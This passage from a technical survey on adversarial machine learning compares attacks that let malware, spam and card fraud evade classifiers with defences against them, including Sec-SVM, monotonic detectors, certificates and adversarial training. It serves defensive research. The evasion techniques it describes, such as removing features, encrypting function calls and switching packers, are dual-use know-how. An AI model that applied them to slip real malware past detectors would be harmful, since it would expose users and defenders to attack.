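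Pierazzi and colleagues' method evaded two linear detectors 100% of the time, but it evaded DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, only a quarter of the time. REPLICANT, which learns from experience which changes to make, evaded DRMD 90% of the time with the same modifications, so DRMD had seemed robust because the earlier method's search was weak.

Attackers do worse when they don't know what kind of detector they face. Across all combinations of substitute and target detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues' method succeeded 65.2% of the time, not far above the 59.4% for random choice. REPLICANT reached 78.8%. These figures depend on how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it counts as malware. When McFadden and colleagues raised that threshold from two to four, REPLICANT's average rose to 94.1%.

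McFadden and colleagues computed these results from each modification's known effect on the features and excluded modifications that conflict with one another. This made hundreds of thousands of tests practical, but it assumes that the recorded effects hold for every app. Unexpected side effects could make some attacks fail when someone builds the app.

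## Classifiers built to resist sparse changes

The smallest l1 change that brings a linear score g to zero has size |g| / max|wᵢ|, so a defender can force larger changes by keeping the largest weight small. The toy fraud detector has weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1. If features can change by any amount and changes to all features count equally, a fraudster whose payment scores 2 needs to change account history by only 0.5. Suppose the defender redistributes the same total weight of 9 and the payment still scores 2.

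| Weights | Smallest l1 attack | Smallest l2 attack | Smallest l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| 2.25 each | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Equal weights raise the smallest l1 attack to 0.889, while putting all the weight on one feature lowers it to 0.222. The l-infinity attack stays the same because its size depends only on the total weight.

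Designers often prefer sparse classifiers, in which most weights are zero, because they run faster and are easier to interpret. But a sparse classifier is weak against an attacker who wants to change few features. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a spam filter with a reduced dictionary, which may be as accurate as before on ordinary email but much easier to evade. They propose selecting features to maximise accuracy plus a multiple of the average number of changes needed for evasion. This is slow because it requires retraining the classifier and simulating attacks for every candidate feature set.

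### Why the penalty should be the dual of the attacker's norm

A defender can also control the weights during training by adding a penalty on them, called a regulariser, to the training error. In a support vector machine, the error on each example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), where y is +1 for fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall.

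Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, asked how much damage an adversary can do by altering the training examples. If the alterations have a total l1 size of at most c, the worst possible loss is

Σ max(0, 1 − y·g(x)) + c · max|wᵢ|

The proof has two steps. First, each unit of change moves a score by at most the largest absolute weight, so the whole budget can add at most c · max|wᵢ| to the loss, however the adversary divides it. Second, the adversary can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because any further change in the wrong direction adds to that example's loss.

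Training against worst-case l1 noise is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the largest weight. For noise measured in other norms, the penalty is on the dual norm of the weights. The standard support vector machine penalises the l2 size of the weights, which matches l2 noise. An l1 penalty, the usual way to get a sparse classifier, matches l-infinity noise.

A penalty on the largest weight evens the weights out. Suppose two features always have the same value, so only the sum of their weights affects the training error. If that sum has to be 4, the penalty is 4 when one feature has all the weight and 2 when the weight is split equally. An l1 penalty is 4 in both cases. The equal split also doubles the l1 change an attacker needs, at least if the attacker can change one feature without the other.

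The equivalence depends on several assumptions:

- **Some errors remain:** no linear classifier gets every training example right. Otherwise the adversary may have to spend part of the budget before the loss starts to rise, and the formula gives only an upper bound.
- **The noise is symmetric:** the adversary can raise a feature as easily as lower it. This is false for PDF keywords, which an attacker can add but not remove.
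- **All examples share one budget:** Xu and colleagues argue that giving each example its own budget would be too pessimistic, because the total noise would grow with the size of the training set.

The shared budget suits noise but not fraud, because one fraudster's changes don't use up another's budget. If every example can change by up to c, the worst-case loss for each is max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + c · max|wᵢ|). The attack still affects the loss only through the largest absolute weight, so the same norm matters, but the problem no longer reduces to adding a single penalty.

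### Five penalties against spam and malicious PDFs

Demontis and colleagues tested this theory on support vector machines that differed only in their penalty.

| Classifier | Penalty on the weights | Sparse weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared l2 size | No |
| Infinity-norm | Largest weight | No |
| 1-norm | l1 size | Yes |
| Elastic-net | Mix of l1 and squared l2 | Adjustable |
| Octagonal | Mix of l1 and largest weight | Adjustable |

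The octagonal penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ·max|wᵢ|, is their own compromise between security and sparsity for devices with little memory or processing power. Raising ρ makes the classifier more secure against sparse attacks, and lowering it makes the weights sparser.

The spam and PDF malware experiments each used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training and half for testing, and were repeated five times with new samples. The attacker knew the classifier's weights. In spam, the attacker could add or remove any of the words the filter used. In PDF files, the attacker could only increase keyword counts, each up to the highest value in the training data.

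The infinity-norm classifier lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew, as the theory predicts for an l1 attacker. The octagonal classifier was reasonably secure with much sparser weights. In an example with a handwritten digit, these two classifiers also resisted the l1 attack best, but the standard and elastic-net classifiers did better against the l2 attack. The data sets were small. Demontis and colleagues also tuned every classifier partly for even and sparse weights, so the experiment doesn't show how each penalty would do if tuned for accuracy alone.

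They measured evenness by

E = Σ|wᵢ| / (d · max|wᵢ|)

where d is the number of features. E is 1 when all weights are equally large and 1/d when only one is nonzero. The toy detector has an evenness of 9/16, or about 0.56. For a fixed score and total weight, the smallest l1 attack is proportional to E.

On the PDF data, however, the octagonal classifier was more secure than the standard one despite its lower evenness, E. An attacker who can only add keywords benefits only from negative weights, but E counts all the weights. Suppose one detector has weights of 5, 1, −1 and −1, and another has 2, 2, −2 and −2. Their E values are 0.4 and 1. If a malicious file scores 4 on both, the attacker must add four keywords to bring the first score to zero, but only two for the second. A defender who compared these detectors by E would therefore choose the one that is easier to evade. Demontis and colleagues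 consider the problem negligible because E still helped them tune the classifiers.

### Limits on every weight

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) introduced Sec-SVM, the hardened Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded. Sec-SVM sets a lower and an upper limit on each weight instead of penalising the largest weight. If a training step pushes a weight past a limit, the algorithm moves it back. The limits have much the same effect as the penalty, and the designer can tighten them for features that are easier to manipulate.

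The designers chose the limits by simulating attacks on held-out data. They maximised the sum of the detection rate without an attack and 0.01 times the average detection rate under attack, so they gave up very little ordinary accuracy for security. The data consisted of 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, and they selected 10,000 features from more than a million.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless apps, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard support vector machine (SVM) when nobody was attacking. An attacker who knew the weights could reduce the standard SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change 15 to reduce Sec-SVM's rate to the same level. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

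Sec-SVM lost much more accuracy in Pierazzi and colleagues' tests on newer apps, where it missed about three times as much malware as the standard detector before any attack. It also fails once a malicious app has been changed enough, because the app then has almost the same features as harmless ones and no choice of weights can separate them.

The limits chosen for Sec-SVM were tighter for weights that count towards "harmless" than for those that count towards "malicious", so the best attack mostly removed features instead of adding them. Removing a feature is harder, because the attacker may have to encrypt a function call and decrypt it when the app runs, and a mistake can break the app. If the designer doesn't allow any weight to count towards "harmless", adding features can't lower the score.

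### Detectors that additions cannot fool

A malware detector is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers its score. In an earlier example, a malicious app with a score of 3 lowered its score by adding a map screen, which had a weight of −4. In a monotonic linear detector, every weight would be at least zero, so adding the map or any other feature would not lower the score.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs from boosted trees. The guarantee requires features that an attacker can easily change in one direction at most, so they had to redesign some of them:

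- Attackers can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily get one. The feature is therefore 1 if the signature is missing.
- Attackers can easily switch between packers (tools that hide a program's contents), so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.
- A program can load the same library function in two ways, so one feature covers both.
- Counts of file operations become yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

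They dropped features that attackers can easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues trained on scans from before a given date, tested on later scans, and averaged the results over five dates. The monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9%. They call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from monotonicity and how much from using fewer features.

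A combined detector, which raises an alarm if either detector does, nearly eliminated the loss, catching 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and the attacks covered by the guarantee can't make it miss any of those programs. The other 17% could still evade detection.

The guarantee covers altered versions of malware that the detector already catches, not new malware. Without retraining, a monotonic detector trained in March 2013 caught only 44% of malware by June 2014, and its false alarm rate rose to 4.6%.

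### Why monotonicity costs accuracy

A monotonic detector can't use evidence that a program is harmless. An ordinary detector can lower the score of an app that reads text messages if it also has the usual features of a messaging app, but a monotonic detector can't. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector has to flag both or miss the malware.

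Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started with neural networks with no negative weights, which are monotonic, and then relaxed the restriction to regain accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, kept the guarantee of monotonicity and changed the network's design.

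The MalSets detector converts each of an app's features into 200 non-negative numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps the largest value among all the features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights to get a score. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. The network that produces the numbers needs no restriction on its weights. Its input is a general text encoder's representation of each feature's name, so features that first appear after training can still affect the score.

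Herzog and colleagues trained several Android malware detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that were correct on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the success rate of a white-box attack that could add at most 100 pieces of harmless code.

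| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success on the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

No attack succeeded against any of the monotonic versions, as their design guarantees. Sec-SVM scored 26.9 without an attack, and the white-box attack always evaded it.

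MalSets is about as accurate as ordinary boosted trees, so a defender no longer has to accept a weak detector to get the guarantee. But it scores about 10 points lower than the same detector without the monotonic restriction. Part of its advantage over other monotonic detectors comes from using more features. Herzog and colleagues report that with the usual 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps have all their features present in some harmless app, compared with 3% when every feature is included.

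Retraining can also make monotonicity less valuable. In another test, attackers altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly updates. MalSets scored 38.4 whether attackers stopped as soon as an app passed as harmless or pushed it far enough past the threshold that the system probably wouldn't send it to a human for labelling. The unrestricted version scored 36.7 in the first case and 30.3 in the second. Monotonicity therefore added less than two points against attackers who stopped early, while it lowers the score by almost 10 when nobody attacks.

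### Changes that monotonicity does not cover

Microsoft points out that an attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model.

Some changes remove one feature and add another. For example, a program can replace the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*). The count for CreateFile falls, so a monotonic detector may lower the program's score. A feature that counts both functions together doesn't change. Features that measure proportions are also unsafe, because adding text to a program lowers the share of every character that the new text doesn't contain.

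Gimenez and colleagues prove that if the changes available to an attacker can never lower a feature, and raising a feature can never lower the detector's score, no sequence of those changes can hide a detected program. They also prove a converse, that any detector which resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably processed features. The converse doesn't help a designer find good features from scratch, because a robust detector's own verdict is already a feature that the attacker can't lower.

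### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

A monotonic detector's guarantee covers changes of any size, but only in one direction. Other guarantees, called certificates, each prove that no change to a particular input, in any direction and up to a stated size, can flip its label.

For a linear classifier, |g| / max|wᵢ| is an l1 certificate. If the features are yes-or-no, the same calculation also gives an l0 certificate. For example, if no weight in a detector exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, an app that scores 3 needs at least six changes to reach zero. If the features are unbounded numbers, a linear classifier has no useful l0 certificate, because a large enough change to any feature with a nonzero weight can flip the label. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack also provides certificates for decision trees.

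Neural networks are harder to analyse directly. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. For an l1 certificate, the defender can add noise to each feature, spread evenly over an interval of width s. A change of l1 size r alters the distribution of noisy copies by a share of at most r/s. If a share p of the copies led to an alarm before the change, at least p − r/s still do afterwards. The alarm is therefore safe against any change smaller than s(p − 1/2). With s = 2 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers changes up to 0.8. (The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.)

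A wider interval gives a larger certificate for the same p, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify. This noise also suits amounts better than categories, since it can give a category such as "iPhone" a fractional value.

For an l0 certificate, the defender can hide most of the features at random instead. Suppose each copy of the input reveals only five of 100 features. An attacker who changes six features affects only the copies that reveal at least one of them, which is 27% of all copies. If 80% of the copies originally led to an alarm, at least 53% still do, so the majority vote is still an alarm. Seven changes would affect 31% of the copies, which could be enough to flip the vote. The drawback is that the classifier sees only five features at a time.

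Gimenez and colleagues report that randomised smoothing significantly reduced accuracy in earlier work on Windows malware. They also consider guarantees against small changes unrealistic for malware, because its victims don't inspect the code and the attacker can add as much as they like. A certificate for six features wouldn't cover the much larger changes that evaded Sec-SVM.

Certificates that cover only a few changes are more useful when the attacker has to buy each change separately. In Kireev and colleagues' card payment data, a certificate covering changes to any two attributes would rule out the 30-cent attack. The attacker can change only three attributes, so the bank could get this certificate without smoothing by running the detector on every combination of their available values.

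## Whether training on simplified attacks protects against realisable ones

Adversarial training doesn't restrict a classifier's design the way monotonicity does, but it needs many attacked inputs, so the time taken to produce each one matters. Attacking a feature vector takes a short calculation, while attacking a program may require editing the file and checking the result many times.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares how long simplified and realistic attacks take to run. On Windows malware, projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds per attacked sample, while AIMED, a genetic algorithm that edits the program file, took 45.3 seconds. Attacking 10,000 samples would take 20 seconds with the first method and more than five days with the second. The realistic attack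 took only about eight times as long as the simplified one for network traffic, and four to five times as long for text. Writing a realistic attack also often requires expert knowledge. Defenders would save a lot of work if training on simplified attacks protected just as well.

### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, and then tested the classifiers against realistic attacks. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the same number of realistic attacks.

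The simplified attack on text swaps characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading tool undid 87.4% of the successful character swaps but only 7.3% of TextFooler's changes. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, against PWWS, a second synonym attack that was not used to train any of the models.

| Data set | No hardening | Trained on character swaps | Trained on synonyms |
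|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Training on character swaps gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Generating four times as many swaps didn't close the gap. Even the models trained on synonyms still misclassified more than half of the attacked texts.

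The botnet results were very different. The features describe network traffic and must be consistent with one another. For example, sending more packets always means sending more bytes. An attack called FENCE changes related features together to keep them consistent. Projected gradient descent does not enforce these constraints, and every example it produced violated them. Training on these impossible examples still raised robust accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three data sets, from 0%, 71% and 85%.

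Training on the unrealistic attack also reduced the detector's ordinary performance less than training on FENCE, the realistic attack. On one data set, the detector's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with training on the unrealistic attack, and from 80.0 to 71.9 with training on FENCE.

On malware, the unrealistic attacks gave little or no protection, however many of them Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

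To explain the results, they compared the directions in which the attacks moved the inputs. On the botnet data, the average cosine similarity between the realistic and unrealistic changes was 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Projected gradient descent changed every feature it could and FENCE changed only a few, but both changed the same feature most. The text attacks also moved inputs in similar directions, but the character swaps clustered in a few areas while the synonym substitutions spread more widely. On the malware data, the unrealistic changes went in different directions from the realistic ones and were much smaller.

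Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the size of the changes part of the explanation, but the botnet results give this limited support. On two of the three data sets, FENCE moved the inputs about four times as far as projected gradient descent did, yet training on the simplified attack still worked, so the direction of the changes seems to have mattered more than their size.

A perfect score against one gradient attack may also overstate robustness. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on botnet traffic, a gradient attack found no successful evasions against networks that a long genetic search evaded almost every time. Those networks had no special training, so the comparison is indirect, but a similar search would be a useful check on the 100% score.

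### Training against changes that cannot happen

A classifier that resists a set of attacks containing every realisable one is safe from realisable attacks, but resisting the unrealisable attacks in the set can make it less accurate.

Suppose a malware detector uses two yes-or-no features. The first records something the malware can't work without, and the second a suspicious file name. The score is 3 × first + second − 2, and the detector flags files that score above 0. A malicious file with both features scores 2. A real attacker can rename the file, which lowers the score to 1, so the detector still catches it. A feature-space attack that may change one feature removes the first one instead, which lowers the score to −1, so the detector misses it.

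Training on that attack could change the score to 2 × first + 2 × second − 1. The detector now flags the malicious file when either feature is removed, but it also flags a harmless file whose only suspicious feature is its name, which the old detector let through. The defender gets more false alarms, and the added protection is against an attack that nobody can carry out.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied conserved features in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. An attacker can't change a conserved feature on its own without breaking what makes the file malicious. Training on ordinary feature-space attacks worked well for PDF malware detectors that look at a file's content, but had limited success with detectors that look at its structure. Keeping the conserved features fixed during the simulated attacks improved both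 kinds of detector. Defenders can therefore make feature-space attacks more useful without building a PDF for each one.

Simplified attacks can also leave out changes that real attackers make, either because a budget limits how many features can change or because side effects aren't modelled. For example, if a simplified attack adds a map screen without the location permission it needs, the detector trains on a combination that no working app has, and not on the one a real attacker would produce.

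### Edits that a real program could cause

A defender who wants realistic training data doesn't necessarily have to build attacked programs. It's enough to know what their features would be.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used this shortcut to harden a model from a widely used commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program does when it runs, such as the files it opens and the system functions it uses. In their method, AutoRobust, a reinforcement learning agent edits these reports and learns by trial and error which edits make the model miss the malware. The agent may make only edits that match a change to a working program. It can add entries and replace most kinds, but it can't remove any. If it renames a file, the new name has to appear throughout the report.

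Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every altered program would have taken about seven years, while editing the reports took 45 hours on average. They checked manually on a few programs that real changes to a program's behaviour could produce such edits.

The data had 8,600 harmless programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three families. Each of the 15 training rounds ran a set of attacks and then retrained the model. For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacking agent from scratch, because the old one would have tested only whether the model had learned to resist that agent's particular attacks. The table gives the new agent's success rate, in per cent, when it could make up to 1,000 or 2,000 edits. An average report has about 1,000 entries.

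| Training | Malicious or harmless? 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | Which family? 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 73.8 | 80.2 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Gradient attacks | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Training on gradient attacks barely helped, and those attacks had little in common with the changes the agent could make. AutoRobust stopped almost every attack without lowering accuracy on unaltered reports. This agrees with the malware result from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

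The test favoured AutoRobust in one respect, since the final attacker was allowed the same edits as the one used in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists a given set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. This result is close to a definition, and it guarantees little in practice because a trained agent may not be the best possible attacker.

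### Carrying a change through a fraud detector's features

Simplified attacks on fraud detectors can take a similar shortcut. A fraudster controls the details of a payment, but the detector also uses features computed from other payments, such as how many the same card has made in the last 24 hours. A simplified attack could raise this count directly from 5 to 12. In reality, other payments would have to move into the 24-hour window, which would also change other counts.

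*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), from the fraud detection company Feedzai, changes the original payment and then updates the features computed from it. Some updates are exact. If a card's payments over the last hour add up to 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to calculate because the change can alter which payments belong in each window. For merchants with many payments, Melo and colleagues look up the feature's average value at the new time. For groups with few payments, they train models to estimate it. They drop the features these models estimate badly, after checking that the detector does about as well without them.

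Melo and colleagues also assign each change a cost, informed by interviews with fraud experts, and describe the values as illustrative. Using a different network address counts for 3 points, a different location 4, a new time up to 18 and a new amount up to 26. Replacing only the card number counts for 33 points, and switching to a completely different card counts for 49.

The method was tested on about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector was a boosted-tree model, and the attack searched for the changes that lowered the fraud score most.

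Adversarial training reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. Without it, moderate attacks cut performance by about 30%, and the strongest attacks left the detector no better than guessing. (Performance here means how well the detector finds fraud when it may flag at most 1% of legitimate payments.)

A larger training budget didn't always make the detector more robust. The detector trained with a budget of 30 points, too few to cover a new card, did best against small attacks. Training with 65 points gave about the same robustness as training with 82, probably because both budgets allow the same kinds of change.

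These results show that training can make a fraud detector resist changes to the original payment, but not how much updating the computed features contributed. Melo and colleagues didn't compare their method with training that attacks the computed features directly, which takes less compute. They also tested only against simulated fraudsters, who could choose from the same changes as the training attacks.

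### Hardened against one attack, open to another

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried to make feature-space training work for Android malware. They attributed the gap between robustness in training and robustness against real apps to side-effect features, so they relaxed the limits on these features to make the simulated attacks cover more. They also trained on a mix of attacks and added a second model to detect suspicious inputs. On one data set, this defence kept at least 83.45% accuracy under 27 attacks, but it did worse against an attack that imitates several harmless apps. On real altered apps, it matched or beat some commercial virus scanners and did worse than others.

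Two years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested eight defences on the same data set with a stronger attack. Earlier tests were flawed partly because they carelessly rounded the fractions that gradient attacks produce for yes-or-no features. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against PAD 8% of the time with the better of two common rounding methods and 37% of the time with a new one.

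Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then designed an attack to change as few features as possible. It evaded PAD 36% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit. Two other defences that used adversarial training failed 97% and 99% of the time with no limit. Defences that relied mainly on a second model to detect attacks did worse, failing more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

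All these attacks were in feature space, so some may not correspond to any working app. They still weaken the case for training on a larger set of attacks than a real attacker can use, because that case depends on the classifier resisting the larger set, which PAD failed to do.

Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing what the attacker will do. In *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a defence designed with some knowledge of the attacks was 89% accurate even when the attacker knew everything about the defence. The same framework won a competition in which neither side knew the other's methods, but it was only 76% accurate on attacked samples. The competition used different data, which may explain part of the drop.

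Realisable training attacks can have the same weakness. McFadden and colleagues hardened their seven Android malware detectors once with Pierazzi and colleagues' method and once with REPLICANT, again using the same modifications for both. The table shows the average success rate (%) of attackers with full access to the hardened detectors.

| Attack in the test | Trained on REPLICANT | Trained on Pierazzi and colleagues' method |
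|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 62.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 16.3 | 35.6 |

Training on REPLICANT gave better average protection than training on Pierazzi and colleagues' method, even against that method's own attacks. McFadden and colleagues explain that Pierazzi and colleagues' method keeps using the same few modifications because it always picks the change that looks best. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the defender can train on all the ones that succeed. Similarly, Tong and colleagues had found that for PDF files, feature-space training generalised better across realisable attacks than training on one particular realisable attack did.

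Results for individual detectors varied widely around these averages. Pierazzi and colleagues' method still evaded the ordinary linear detector every time, even after the detector had been trained on it. One neural network trained on REPLICANT still missed 51% of the apps that the other method had altered.

Hardening with REPLICANT also lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8, while the other method lowered it to 77.3. Over three years, both hardened versions did slightly better than the originals, perhaps because the attacked apps gave them a wider range of malware to learn from.

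Detectors also need regular updates, which can undo the hardening. After monthly retraining on new apps, a REPLICANT attacker succeeded against the hardened detectors 19.4% of the time, up from 0.1%. Adding newly attacked apps to each update kept the figure at 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary updates. A real attacker might adapt to the updates, but the one in this test didn't.

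### Do the rules themselves protect a model?

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded from network intrusion and phishing data that limits on which inputs are realisable make models harder to attack. But an earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, found that attacks on network data could respect such limits and still succeed about as often as attacks on images.

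Adding a rule can only shrink the set of possible attacks, so if the search is thorough, robust accuracy stays the same or rises with every rule, even though the model hasn't changed. If it rises from 40% to 70%, the higher figure may be a better estimate of the current threat, but it doesn't mean that the model has learned anything more reliable. Robust accuracy can also rise because the search misses attacks that satisfy the rules, as CaFA's higher success rate on the phishing data suggests.

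Rules protect a model only if its decisions depend on something the rules stop an attacker from changing. The antivirus model that sorted malware into families didn't meet this condition, since the agent fooled it almost every time while following all the rules. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet tests, the traffic rules constrained the same attack on two data sets, but before any hardening, the same kind of network had a robust accuracy of 0% on one and 85% on the other.

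To test what happens when an attacker gains new options, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with REPLICANT using only half of the available modifications. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When they gave the attacker the remaining modifications in stages, the success rate against the same detectors rose to 91.3%. Most of the apparent safety had therefore come from the limits on the attacker. A defender could measure how much a detector depends on such limits by holding some modifications back from training and using them in the final test.
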